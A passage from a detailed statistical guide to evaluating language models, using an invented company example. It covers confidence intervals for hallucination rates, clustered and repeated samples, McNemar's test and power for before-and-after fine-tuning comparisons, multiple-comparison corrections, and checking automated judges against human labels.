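Simulation can measure coverage directly, because whoever runs it chooses the true rate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1. For each accuracy, they generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), or 80,000 sets in all. They built intervals by several methods and counted how often each method's intervals contained the true accuracy.

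With 100 items, the 95% normal interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, so it missed in about one test in 13 instead of one in 20. Its coverage was even lower with fewer items. The Wilson and Beta intervals stayed close to their nominal coverage even in the smallest tests, and the Clopper-Pearson intervals were too wide.

Bowyer and colleagues call the undercoverage "fairly catastrophic". The shortfall at 100 items is only 2.5 points, but that is an average over true values spread evenly from 0 to 1. A company testing a decent model expects a hallucination rate near zero, where the normal formula is at its worst. If the true rate is 2%, fifty items produce no hallucinations 36% of the time, and the normal interval then has zero width and misses the true rate. An exact binomial calculation puts the normal interval's coverage at this rate and sample size at about 64%, compared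 with 92% for the Wilson interval, which is still short of its target.

The bootstrap also performs poorly. It draws fifty replies at random from the company's fifty, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It recalculates the hallucination rate, repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the rates as the interval. For 6 hallucinations in 50 replies, the interval is about 4% to 22%. If the original fifty contain no hallucinations, neither does any resample, and the interval again has zero width.

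Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals undercovered even with 10,000 resamples, and later work agrees. Anglin ran simulations with 10 to 250 texts and found the normal interval and the basic bootstrap the least accurate of the methods compared. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested true rates from 2% to 98% and drew small samples from real benchmark results. He recommends Wilson for a single yes-or-no rate and advises strongly against the bootstrap below 100 items. Anglin proposes repairing the bootstrap by adding a few imaginary successes and failures before resampling, much as Agresti-Coull does. This is useful for measures that have no simple interval formula, but a hallucination rate has one.

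Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Beta intervals for a single model tested on independent questions. Both take a few lines of code with standard software. The Beta interval depends on its prior, and a uniform prior treats hallucination rates of 5% and 90% as equally likely. With fifty items the prior has little effect, since it is equivalent to only two extra replies. When the researchers simulated models whose true accuracies clustered in one region, the Beta intervals were too wide for small tests, but the problem shrank as the number of items grew.

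They wrote partly in response to Miller (2024), who urged developers in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* to publish normal-theory standard errors with every score. He treats the questions in a test as a sample from an unseen, infinite population. The central limit theorem then gives the standard error directly, and he suggests printing it in parentheses below the score, along with the number of questions. He considers the bootstrap unnecessary for ordinary averages.

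The disagreement is narrower than it looks. Miller argues for normal intervals in tests with many questions, where the choice of formula hardly matters. At 120 hallucinated replies in 1,000, the normal interval is 10.0% to 14.0% and the Wilson interval is 10.1% to 14.2%. His approach also works for scores that aren't yes or no, such as the share of claims in each reply that a document supports, which the Wilson formula can't handle. Bowyer and colleagues accept that normal intervals are adequate for thousands of items and decline to name an exact threshold. Since the Wilson interval takes no extra work and does no worse in large tests, a tester with yes-or-no labels and independent items has little reason to use anything else. With only fifty items, the company should use a Wilson or Beta interval.

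### Why more claims do not replace more items

All the formulas above assume independent results, but claims in the same reply are not independent. If the model has misread the manual, it may get several claims wrong at once. Suppose each of the company's fifty replies contained 20 claims and the company labelled every claim separately. Putting *n* = 1,000 into a formula would then give too narrow an interval.

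The within-reply correlation, ρ, measures this dependence. It is 0 if an error in one claim provides no information about the others in the same reply, and 1 if the claims in a reply are always all right or all wrong. With *m* claims per reply, the variance (the square of the standard error) is larger than for independent claims by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Dividing the number of claims by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With 20 claims per reply and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. The 1,000 claims therefore carry about as much information as 208 independent ones.

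If 40 of the 1,000 claims were unsupported, treating all the claims as independent would give a Wilson interval of 3.0% to 5.4%. Using the effective sample size instead gives 2.1% to 7.6%, more than twice as wide.

Making replies longer soon adds little precision. If claims in the same reply have a correlation of 0.2, fifty replies can never give more information than 50 / 0.2 = 250 independent claims, however many claims each reply contains. Spreading the same labelling work over more replies is much more effective. For example, 1,000 claims from 200 replies of five claims each give as much information as about 556 independent claims. This supports sampling only five claims per reply, as *HALLUHARD* (Fan et al.) does.

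Test items can form clusters too. If the company wrote its fifty questions from ten manuals, five from each, and errors on questions from the same manual had a correlation of 0.2, the fifty items would give about as much information as 28 independent ones. The interval for a 12% rate would then be roughly 4% to 29%.

DROP, a reading-comprehension test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. When Miller allowed for this clustering in results from Anthropic models, the standard error roughly tripled, so the questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. The standard error nearly doubled for a test that translates the same 250 questions into several languages, but rose by only a tenth for another reading test.

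Miller's clustered standard error estimates the correlation between claims in the same reply from the results, so a tester doesn't need to guess it. For every pair of claims in the same reply, it multiplies the two claims' differences from the overall average. It adds up these products, divides the total by the square of the number of claims and adds the result to the ordinary variance. If errors tend to occur together, the total is positive and the standard error grows.

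The correction needs a reasonable number of clusters to work well. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, normal intervals with clustered standard errors still contained the true rate too rarely when tests were small. Only a Bayesian model that gave each cluster its own success rate came close to the target coverage. That model had an advantage because the researchers had generated the data from it. It also did well when they drew the overall success rates from a different distribution, but the data still had the cluster structure the model assumed.

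Anglin found that analytic intervals for nested texts need to use the effective sample size and, because there are few clusters, a multiplier larger than 1.96. The usual multiplier for fifty replies is 2.01, which makes little difference, but for ten manuals it is 2.26.

### What repeated sampling measures

Developers may instead collect more replies by asking the same questions again. Ten replies to each of fifty items give 500 replies but still cover only fifty questions. A company that asked one question fifty times would learn how often the model gets that question wrong, but almost nothing about the others.

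Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes prediction noise from data noise. Prediction noise arises because a model gives different replies to the same question. Data noise arises because a test contains one set of questions when it could have contained another. With *K* replies to each of *n* questions, the variance of the measured rate is

(data variance + prediction variance / *K*) / *n*

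Repeating the questions reduces only the prediction variance, while adding questions reduces both.

Repeating each question helps less the more consistent the model is. If it always hallucinates on the same 12% of questions and never on the rest, repeats add no information about the overall rate. If it has a 12% chance of hallucinating on every question, ten replies to each of fifty questions give as precise an estimate as single replies to 500 questions. Real models fall in between. Miller considers a case where the chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. A second reply to each question cuts the variance of the estimated rate by a third and four replies cut it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. Fifty such questions can therefore never give a more precise estimate than 150 questions answered once each. Ricco and colleagues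 had 30,000 replies per model in their study of resemblance, but those replies covered only 200 questions.

An interval that ignores data noise can miss the true score most of the time. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) tested this in simulations based on results from agents that operate computer programs. When the researchers resampled only the repeated attempts, nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 17% of the time. Coverage rose to 56% when they also resampled the configurations in which the agents worked, and to 95% when they added the scenarios, which completed the hierarchy. The bootstrap can thus work when it resamples every level of the data, but no formula can recover variation that the resampling leaves out.

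Wang criticises the published confidence intervals of a well-known agent benchmark because they reflect only prediction noise. Such intervals are right only if the tester cares about the exact questions in the test, as in his example of a driving test whose questions are public. The company might have a few questions like that, such as one about returns that thousands of customers ask in nearly the same words. Repeating such a question measures how often customers who ask it would get a false answer. Repeats also show whether a hallucination is rare or happens every time, and they can make a comparison between two versions of a model more sensitive.

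Setting the temperature to zero so that the replies agree is not a substitute, because Miller points out that this can turn variation between replies to the same question into variation between questions. If a model has a 40% chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly at its normal setting, it will always get that question wrong at temperature zero. In his example, where the chances of a correct answer are spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, the variance between questions triples. The company should test the model at the temperature its customers will get.

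### How many items are enough

The table shows how much precision the company would gain from a larger test if the observed hallucination rate stayed at 12%. The last column gives the two-sided upper limit for a test that found no hallucinations.

| Test items | Hallucinated | Wilson interval | Width in points | Upper limit after zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 | 5.6% to 23.8% | 18.2 | 7.1% |
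| 200 | 24 | 8.2% to 17.2% | 9.0 | 1.8% |
| 500 | 60 | 9.4% to 15.1% | 5.7 | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 120 | 10.1% to 14.2% | 4.0 | 0.4% |

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many items, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of *n*. At a 12% rate, going from 50 to 200 items narrows the interval by 9 points, while going from 500 to 1,000 narrows it by less than 2 and takes more than three times as much extra labelling. Measuring that rate to within one point either way would take about 4,000 items. When no items fail, the upper limit on the rate falls faster, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of items.

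The number of test items needed depends on the decision. If the company would refuse to release any model that hallucinates on more than 30% of questions, fifty items are enough to show that this model is probably below that limit. If the limit is 10%, even 500 items are too few to tell whether the model exceeds it, because the interval still includes rates just below 10%.

### What no interval covers

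All these intervals are valid only if the items are a random sample of the questions the company cares about. If they aren't, adding more items gives a more precise estimate of the rate for a different set of questions.

Dasu and colleagues' best model hallucinated on 23% of the 270 impossible coding requests in their benchmark, with an interval of 18% to 28%. The researchers also wrote 91 solvable versions of such requests, for example by replacing an invented package with a real one. The same model hallucinated on 9% of these, far below the interval.

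The wording of the items can greatly affect the measured rate. Across the 17 models, the hallucination rate was 64% when the impossible request was for internal documentation and 43% when the user claimed to be learning the language. The choice of prompt explained 34% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15% for the choice of model.

Choosing test questions because the original model failed on them can make fine-tuning seem to help when it has changed nothing. Suppose the company collects fifty questions on which the original model hallucinated, fine-tunes the model and tests it on the same questions. The original rate is 100% by construction. If the original model's replies vary and it hallucinates on these questions only half the time, a second run without fine-tuning would show about 25 hallucinations in 50. The Wilson interval for 25 in 50 is 37% to 63%, so the rate would seem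 to have fallen sharply. The company can avoid this by drawing the questions for its rate at random from real customer traffic and fixing the list before testing.

The formulas also treat the count as exact. If all four of the fine-tuned model's unread replies contained false claims, the count would be 10 in 50, with a Wilson interval of 11% to 33%. Because those replies are unread, the company has to allow for any rate from 6% to 33%, even if its existing labels are all correct.

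## Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

The company calculated its two intervals for the hallucination rate as if each run used a separate sample of questions. Both versions answered the same fifty questions, so the company can compare the runs question by question instead.

### Why both models should answer the same items

If the original model had answered fifty easy questions and the fine-tuned model fifty hard ones, the hallucination rate could have risen even if training had changed nothing. If both versions answer the same questions, effects specific to each question cancel out when the tester subtracts one result from the other, as Bowyer and colleagues explain. The estimated difference is then more precise than with separate samples, provided the two versions tend to fail on the same questions.

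The comparison depends on the items whose label changed. In the invented example, they were distributed as follows.

| | Hallucinated | Format violation |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after | 1 | 3 |
| Only before | 2 | 11 |
| Only after | 5 | 1 |
| Neither time | 42 | 35 |

The 42 items that neither version got wrong in this way, and the one that both got wrong, show how hard the questions were but not which version is better. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of methods for answering questions about videos, therefore treats the number of changed labels as the effective sample size. For the company, that number is 7 for hallucination and 12 for format.

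### McNemar's exact test

The standard test for this situation dates from 1947 and is named after the psychologist Quinn McNemar. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which introduces a Yiddish language model, uses the exact version, which works like this:

1. Give each item a yes-or-no label for both models.
2. Set aside every item with the same label both times.
3. Count the remaining items in each direction.
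4. Suppose that neither direction is more likely than the other. Each changed item is then like the toss of a fair coin.
5. Calculate the probability of a split at least as lopsided as the one observed, in either direction. This is the p-value.

By convention, a result is statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

Seven items changed for hallucination. If fine-tuning made no difference, each was equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. Seven tosses have 2⁷ = 128 equally likely sequences, and five or more heads occur in 21 + 7 + 1 = 29 of them, a probability of 0.227. Doubling this to include splits in the other direction gives a p-value of about 0.45, so a split at least as uneven as 5 to 2 would occur by chance nearly half the time.

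For format, twelve coin tosses have 4,096 possible sequences, and 13 of them contain at least eleven heads (12 with exactly eleven and 1 with twelve). Doubling 13/4,096 gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.006. The same fifty items therefore provide strong evidence that format improved and almost no evidence that hallucination got worse.

With this test, the company could not have shown that a doubling from 3 to 6 hallucinations was significant, whichever items changed. The p-value is lowest when three hallucinations are new and none have disappeared, and even then it is 0.25. The smallest change that brings the p-value below 0.05 is six items in one direction and none in the other. The table gives the most even split that reaches significance for several numbers of changed items.

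| Changed items | Split needed | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | None is enough | 0.063 at best |
| 6 | 6 to 0 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 8 to 0 | 0.008 |
| 9 | 8 to 1 | 0.039 |
| 12 | 10 to 2 | 0.039 |
| 20 | 15 to 5 | 0.041 |

*SudoBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within their authorization, includes a table of this kind for its 45 scenarios. This is good practice, since anyone can work out the figures before running a model.

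With many changed items, testers often replace the exact coin-toss calculation with an approximation based on the chi-square distribution. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) switches to the approximation at 25 changed items. The two methods can disagree near the threshold. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared two models on 10,042 questions and found a gap of 0.46 percentage points. The p-value was 0.049 by the approximation and 0.054 by the exact calculation. Software can do the exact calculation for large counts too, so the company may as well always use it.

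Neither version of the test can correct for missing labels. If three of the five newly hallucinated items had unreadable replies before fine-tuning, leaving out those three items changes a 5-to-2 split into a 2-to-2 split.

### How many items a doubling needs

The power of a test is the probability that it finds a difference of a given size when the difference is real. Testers usually aim for 80%. If the two models answer independent samples of questions, and their true rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, each model needs about

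(1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

items. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For rates of 6% and 12%, this is 7.85 × 0.162 / 0.0036, or about 350 items per model.

When both models answer the same items, the middle term becomes *d* − (*p*₂ − *p*₁)², where *d* is the share of items whose label changes. For a given difference in rates, the company needs fewer items when fewer labels change.

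| Design | Items needed to tell 6% from 12% |
|---|---|
| Independent samples | about 350 per model |
| Same items, 14% of labels change | about 300 |
| Same items, 10% of labels change | about 210 |
| Same items, 6% of labels change | about 120 |

The last row is the best possible case, in which fine-tuning adds hallucinations and never removes any. The exact test needs slightly more items than these approximations give. In the company's test, 7 of 50 labels changed (14%), so pairing would reduce the number of items needed by only about a sixth, because the two versions mostly hallucinated on different questions.

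Pairing often helps more when the measure is accuracy, because models tend to miss many of the same hard questions. Across 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that the unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many items as the paired one, with a range from 1.33 to 5.39. Even so, four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the MMLU-Pro top ten were too small to detect with 80% power, although the test has 12,032 questions.

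He also warns that sample-size calculators are easy to misuse. Several popular ones return a figure meant for independent samples, which users may multiply by one minus the correlation between the models' results to account for pairing. For accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, this gives 515 items, but the correct number is 1,028.

Statistical power depends on how many labels change, so a larger effect may be less convincing than a smaller one. In the video audit, giving models extra evidence changed only 2.5% to 7.5% of labels, while showing them different frames changed more. With the same number of questions, a 3.0-point gain from the extra evidence was therefore more informative than a 3.5-point gain from the different frames.

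### Why "not significant" does not mean "no harm"

If fine-tuning doubled the company's true hallucination rate from 6% to 12%, and labels changed as often as they did in the test, fifty items would give a significant result only about one time in ten. The company should therefore expect to see p-values like 0.45 often, even when the model has got worse. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* says that even with 200 items, finding no significant difference between ways of choosing video frames "establishes very little".

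An interval for the change is more informative than the p-value. Bowyer and colleagues simulated paired tests and found that the usual intervals, based on a normal approximation, contained the true difference too rarely when there were few items. They recommend a Bayesian calculation that models the pairing, but consider it reasonable to use a simpler one that ignores the pairing. The simpler method draws many values from each model's Beta distribution and subtracts one set from the other. With 3 hallucinated replies before fine-tuning and 6 after, the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about 6 percentage points to a rise of about 18. The probability that the fine-tuned model has the higher rate is about 84%, which is hardly reassuring even though the difference is far from significant.

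To claim that fine-tuning did no serious harm, the company needs a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest rise in the hallucination rate it would accept. It can make the claim only if the whole interval for the change lies below the margin. With a margin of 3 points, an interval with an upper limit of 18 points does not support the claim.

The company has to choose the margin before the test so that it can't pick one that the result happens to satisfy. One way is to base the margin on the trade-off between correct and hallucinated replies. If the company expects fine-tuning to raise correct replies by 8 points, and would give up three correct replies to avoid one hallucinated reply, the benefit outweighs the harm as long as hallucinated replies rise by less than about 2.7 points.

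Ruling out a small rise in hallucination rate takes a large test. If both versions had a true rate of 6%, the company would need about 980 questions per model to rule out a 3-point rise with 80% power. It would need about 520 if both versions answered the same questions and the label changed on 6% of them. A statistically significant rise can still be within the margin. With 100,000 questions, for example, a rise from 6.0% to 6.5% would be highly significant but still smaller than 3 points.

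Researchers often report that a fine-tuned model is no worse than the original without stating how large a drop they would accept. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2026), Lu, Dhanda and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 400 synthetic examples based on the Prisoner's Dilemma so that it would act on explicit economic preferences. They used SimpleQA to check for side effects on factual answers. The original and fine-tuned models both scored 0.38, and the researchers called the scores comparable.

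The chart plots one minus the hallucination rate, so both models were wrong on 62% of the questions they attempted. Higher bars are better, and OpenAI's o1, at 0.59, was the most reliable model shown. Reading the bars as hallucination rates would reverse the ranking. Lu and colleagues give no confidence interval, margin of error or number of questions for this comparison. If each model had attempted 4,000 questions, the difference between them would be uncertain by about 2 percentage points either way, and "comparable" would be a reasonable description. With 100 questions, the number of prompts they used in a separate test of resistance to misuse, the uncertainty would be about 13 points, and "comparable" would mean little.

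### The financial fine-tuning study

Some effects are so large that statistical power is not a concern. In Li and Liu's study, fine-tuning raised the share of financial summaries containing an invented sum of money from 5.4% to 82.5%. It is harder to tell whether the labels are right, because a program assigned them by matching patterns in the text.

Of the 240 source texts, 160 were synthetic and 80 were excerpts from companies' annual reports. Half of each kind contained amounts. The other half had none, although they could include percentages. Three versions of the model summarised every text: the original, one trained on financial writing, and one trained further on financial questions and arithmetic. The program checked the summaries for three levels of unsupported statement.

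| Level | Original | Financial writing | With questions and arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overt: a sum with a currency, such as "USD 1.3 billion" | 5.4% | 82.5% | 90.8% |
| A quantity without a currency, such as "3.3 billion" | 3.3% | 34.6% | 45.8% |
| An implied claim, such as "revenue increased" | 17.9% | 3.8% | 13.3% |

The overt hallucination label changed for 189 summaries between the original model and the first fine-tuned version. The published test statistic implies that 187 of them changed to hallucinated and 2 changed the other way. Sampling error could not plausibly produce that split. The paper reports the original model's rate as 5.8% in one table and as 15 summaries (6.3%) in another, but the difference hardly matters here.

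The improvement in the last row, which seems to contradict the other rows, is mostly a detector error. The measured rate of implied hallucinations fell from 17.9% to 3.8% after fine-tuning on financial writing, with a p-value below 0.001 on McNemar's test, but most of the original model's flags were false alarms. The pattern matcher could flag a summary for faithfully repeating a phrase such as "remained stable" from the source text. Li and Liu inspected a sample of the flagged summaries and concluded that the original model's true rate was near zero. McNemar's test can't reveal this error because it uses the detector's labels without checking them.

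The detector's errors probably do not explain the rise in overt hallucination. Two people labelled a sample of summaries from all the versions. Where they agreed, the detector had wrongly flagged 7 of 54 clean summaries and missed 1 of 88 hallucinated ones. Six of the seven false alarms were on summaries in which the original model had correctly copied amounts from annual reports. These errors raise the original model's measured hallucination rate, so the true rise is probably larger than reported. Even if the detector had wrongly flagged 13% of all 240 summaries from the first fine-tuned version, 167 of its 198 flags would remain, a rate of 70%.

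The texts that contained no amounts give a cleaner comparison, because they give the model no sums to copy. On these texts, fine-tuning caused the model to invent sums of money. The program flagged 1 of 120 summaries from the original model, 116 from the version trained on financial writing and 108 from the version whose training also included questions and arithmetic.

Li and Liu's second conclusion, that the arithmetic training made matters worse, is less secure. On these 120 texts the rate fell from 96.7% to 90.0%. The overall increase from 82.5% to 90.8% comes from the texts that did contain amounts, where the rate rose from 69.2% to 91.7%. The program made most of its known errors on those texts, where it had to distinguish invented amounts from copied ones. Those errors involved the original model, so they may not have affected the two fine-tuned versions much, but such errors could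 more easily account for a gap of 8 points than one of 77.

The third version also had more training data, 3,500 examples instead of 1,000. To separate the two explanations, Li and Liu trained another version on 3,500 examples of financial writing alone. Its overt hallucination rate was 64.6%, lower than with 1,000 examples, so extra data of the same kind did not raise the rate. However, on synthetic texts this version repeated one sentence until it reached the length limit, which left less room for hallucinations.

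### Several metrics at once

The company counts correct replies, hallucinations, abstentions and format violations. If fine-tuning had changed none of these and the four tests were independent, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one significant result would be about 19%. The same calculation gives 30% for the seven general benchmark scores that Lu and colleagues reported.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With four metrics, the threshold becomes 0.0125, and the company's format result is still significant, with a p-value of 0.006. Li and Liu made three comparisons between models at each level, so their threshold was 0.017. For the difference in overt rates between their two fine-tuned versions, the p-value was 0.015 by Fisher's exact test, which ignores pairing, and 0.005 by McNemar's test.

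Bonferroni becomes very strict when there are dozens of comparisons. *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (2026), which compared many pairs of models with McNemar's test, used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction instead. This method ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/*m*, the second with 2 × 0.05/*m* and so on, where *m* is the number of tests. Every result up to the last one that passes counts as significant. This limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results to 5%, rather than limiting the chance of getting any false alarm at all.

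Both corrections make harms and benefits harder to detect. A developer who added ten minor metrics to a report and corrected for all of them could turn a significant rise in hallucination into a non-significant one. The developer can avoid this by naming the main metrics in advance. If the model will be released only when hallucinations and wrong abstentions both stay within their margins, no correction is needed, because a false pass on one metric alone can't get the model released. However, the evaluation needs more test items because the model has to pass both tests.

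### Training seeds

Two fine-tuning runs on the same data can produce models with different error rates if they use different random seeds. A seed is the number that starts a computer's sequence of random choices, and it can determine the order of the training examples and the starting values of any added parameters. McNemar's test compares two particular models. That is enough if the company will release exactly the model it tested, but not if it wants to know whether the same training will work again next month. Li and Liu describe one trained model of each kind, so their tests have the same limit, though an effect as large as theirs is unlikely to depend on the seed.

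In *From Misleading Queries to Accurate Answers*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) repeated their measurements. They trained models in three stages to notice misleading information in a question, correct it and then answer. One test asked models to reply YES or NO to whether a summary contained a hallucination. A reply was invalid if it included both words or neither. Across 10,000 test items, a small Llama model gave invalid replies 13.67% of the time before training and 3.55% afterwards.

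A third model, trained on the same data with ordinary fine-tuning, gave invalid replies 8.73% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore accounts for about half of the total fall, and the new method accounts for the rest. With 10,000 items, both reductions are far larger than sampling error. The check is loose, because a long essay that includes the word YES passes.

The model's accuracy on the same task rose from 27.2% to 57.4%. Fewer invalid replies can account for at most 10 of those 30 points, so the model also became better at the judgement itself.

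Li and colleagues report accuracy as an average over three random runs, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points for the trained model. Sampling error from 10,000 items would be only about 0.5 points, so most of the variation came from differences between runs. Retraining can't be the only cause, since the original model also varied by 2.3 points without any training. With only three runs, the 95% interval for the trained model's average accuracy extends about 5.7 points either way, although it is still far from the 35.0% achieved by ordinary fine-tuning. The paper gives no standard deviations for the rates of invalid replies, so readers can't tell how much those varied.

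Keeping the best of several seeds tends to make the measured hallucination rate too low. Suppose the company fine-tuned five versions, all with a true hallucination rate of 12%, and released the one with the fewest hallucinated replies on the fifty items. If their results were independent, the released version would have about 3.5 hallucinated replies on average, an apparent rate of 7%. Testing it on a second set of items, used only after the choice was made, would give an unbiased estimate.

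### Prompts and decoding settings

A before-and-after comparison isolates the effect of fine-tuning only if everything else stays the same. Li and Liu ran every version at temperature zero. The GPT-4o comparison is less clear because the researchers' prompt asked for an answer without explanation, but the chart labels the original model "CoT" (chain of thought, or reasoning in writing before answering). If the original model had a different prompt, fine-tuning could have helped or hurt performance even though the scores were equal.

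Using the same prompt for both models can also make the comparison unfair. The company's fine-tuned model was trained on many examples of the JSON format, while the original model has only the instructions. Adding two sample replies to the original's prompt might remove most of its 14 violations without any training. The company should use one prompt for both models if it wants to learn what fine-tuning did. If it is deciding which system to release, it should give each model the best prompt it can write, using items outside the test. It can make both comparisons with only 200 replies by running both models with both prompts.

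Because replies vary randomly, some labels would change even if the company ran the original model twice. A second run of that model on the same items shows how many. *DRBENCHER* (2026), a test of agents that look up facts and calculate with them, collected three replies to each of its 268 questions and took a majority vote before applying McNemar's test. Voting makes the labels more stable, but each label then records only the majority result. With three replies per question, a model with a 12% chance of hallucinating in each reply would be labeled as hallucinating on only about 4% of questions. For a company worried about occasional false answers, it is better to record the share of hallucinated replies for each item and average the differences between the two models.

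## Checking an automated judge against human labels

The significance tests treated every label as correct. If a judge assigned the labels, some of them are wrong, and the company needs to know how many and in which direction. It can find out by having people label some of the same replies.

### How to run the check

The check starts with a written labelling rule that both the human labellers and the judge must follow. The company's nine-point rule is adequate. If the judge's prompt accepted true statements that are absent from the documents while the human labellers rejected them, the comparison would measure the difference between two sets of instructions.

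Next, the company draws replies at random from the two model versions it wants to compare, mixes them together, and removes anything that shows which version wrote each reply. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, argue against the faster method of having a model write false answers on purpose, because those errors differ from the ones that arise when people use a chat model normally. A judge that catches the deliberate errors might still miss the ones that occur in normal use.

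At least two people then label every reply separately, without seeing the judge's verdict, because people who see it may simply agree with it. Labellers also need practice. For *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025) trained labellers on worked examples, then ran a pilot of 350 tasks in which reviewers checked all the work. Labellers had to reach 80% accuracy before the main work began.

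When two labels differ, a third person can decide, or the two labellers can discuss the reply with the documents open. The company should keep the original labels, because they show how hard the task is for people. When a disagreement exposes a gap in the rule, the company should amend the rule and relabel every reply the change affects.

Finally, the company splits the labelled replies in two. It uses one part to improve the judge's prompt, then freezes the prompt, model version and settings and runs the judge once on the other part. Both versions' replies to a question belong in the same part, because otherwise the company may tune the prompt on one reply and test it on the other. If the company edits the prompt again after a disappointing result, it needs fresh labelled replies for the next test.

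The replies in the second part, which have both human labels and the judge's, form the calibration set.

### Agreement, kappa, sensitivity and specificity

Suppose the calibration set has 100 replies in valid JSON, and people label 10 of them as hallucinated. These figures are invented too.

| | Judge flags | Judge does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: hallucinated | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| People: not hallucinated | 4 | 86 | 90 |
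| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The automated judge matches the human labels on 92 replies, but a judge that never flagged anything would match them on 90.

Cohen's kappa allows for this by subtracting the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The people and the judge each flag 10% of replies as hallucinated. If their labels were unrelated, they would both flag a reply 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both pass it 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so chance agreement is 82%. Observed agreement is 92%, which gives a kappa of (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.56. For the judge that never flags anything, chance agreement and observed agreement are both 90%, so kappa is 0.

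Kappa combines two kinds of error, missed hallucinations and false alarms, which have different consequences for the company. Sensitivity is the share of hallucinated replies that the judge flags, here 6 of 10, or 60%. Specificity is the share of the remaining replies that it does not flag, here 86 of 90, or 96%. Many papers call sensitivity "recall" and report it with precision, the share of flagged replies that are hallucinated, here also 6 of 10.

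Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which gives 0.56. It equals kappa in this table only because the judge made as many false alarms as misses.

### How kappa depends on the hallucination rate

Suppose the company used the same judge, with the same sensitivity and specificity, on sets of replies with different shares of hallucinations. On average it would get these results:

| Share hallucinated | Agreement | Precision | Kappa | Youden's J |
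|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 12% | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| 2% | 95% | 22% | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| 10% | 92% | 60% | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 30% | 85% | 85% | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| 50% | 78% | 93% | 0.56 | 0.56 |

As hallucinations become rarer, agreement rises because most replies are clean and the judge usually labels clean replies correctly. Kappa falls because chance agreement rises faster. At a 2% hallucination rate, the judge's false alarms outnumber the hallucinations it catches by more than three to one.

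If the company improved its model and the true hallucination rate fell from 10% to 2%, the judge's kappa would drop from 0.56 to 0.30, even though the judge had not changed. For the same reason, a kappa from a benchmark in which half the replies are hallucinated is a poor guide to how the judge will do on ordinary customer questions. On a widely used scale, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial" agreement, regardless of how common the labels are.

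### The case for Youden's J

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend choosing judges by Youden's J instead. Most of them work at Meta, and they want a judge that is good at comparing models. If a model's true hallucination rate is *x*, the judge will flag a share

*y* = sensitivity × *x* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *x*)

of its replies. When the true rates of two models differ by some amount, the flagged rates differ by J times that amount. With the judge in the table, a true rise from 6% to 12% would appear as a rise from 7.8% to 11.1%, so a difference of 6 points shrinks to 3.3. If J were 0, the flagged rates would be the same on average however much the models differed.

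For reporting, Collot and colleagues prefer balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. It equals (J + 1) / 2, so it ranks judges in the same order as J, but it looks like an ordinary accuracy score. The judge in the table has a balanced accuracy of 78%, and a judge that never flags anything has 50%.

One example compares two judges on 1,000 replies, of which 83 contain a safety violation. Judge A catches 63 violations and raises 133 false alarms. Judge B catches 47 and raises 69 false alarms. B has higher accuracy (90% against 85%) and higher kappa (0.42 against 0.38). A has the higher Youden's J (0.61 against 0.49), because B's advantage in accuracy and kappa comes mostly from the large number of replies without violations.

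In 100,000 simulated choices among three random judges, selecting by balanced accuracy identified the judge that ranked models best in 75.2% of cases, compared with 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1, which combines precision and recall. The simulation drew each judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate evenly from 0 to 1, so about half of the judges were worse than chance. Balanced accuracy might have a smaller advantage for a company choosing among several decent judges.

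Youden's J leaves out the random variation that false alarms add to a measured rate. In another of Collot and colleagues' examples, two judges check 1,000 replies for compliance with a required format, and 200 of the replies break it. Judge A catches 50 violations and wrongly flags 20 good replies, while Judge B catches 40 and wrongly flags none. Balanced accuracy is slightly higher for A, at 61% to 60%. But to tell a model with a 20% violation rate from one with 25% at 80% power, the usual formula for independent samples gives about 8,700 replies from each model with Judge A, about 6,700 with Judge B, and 1,100 with perfect labels. Judge B is the better choice for that comparison, even though its J is lower.

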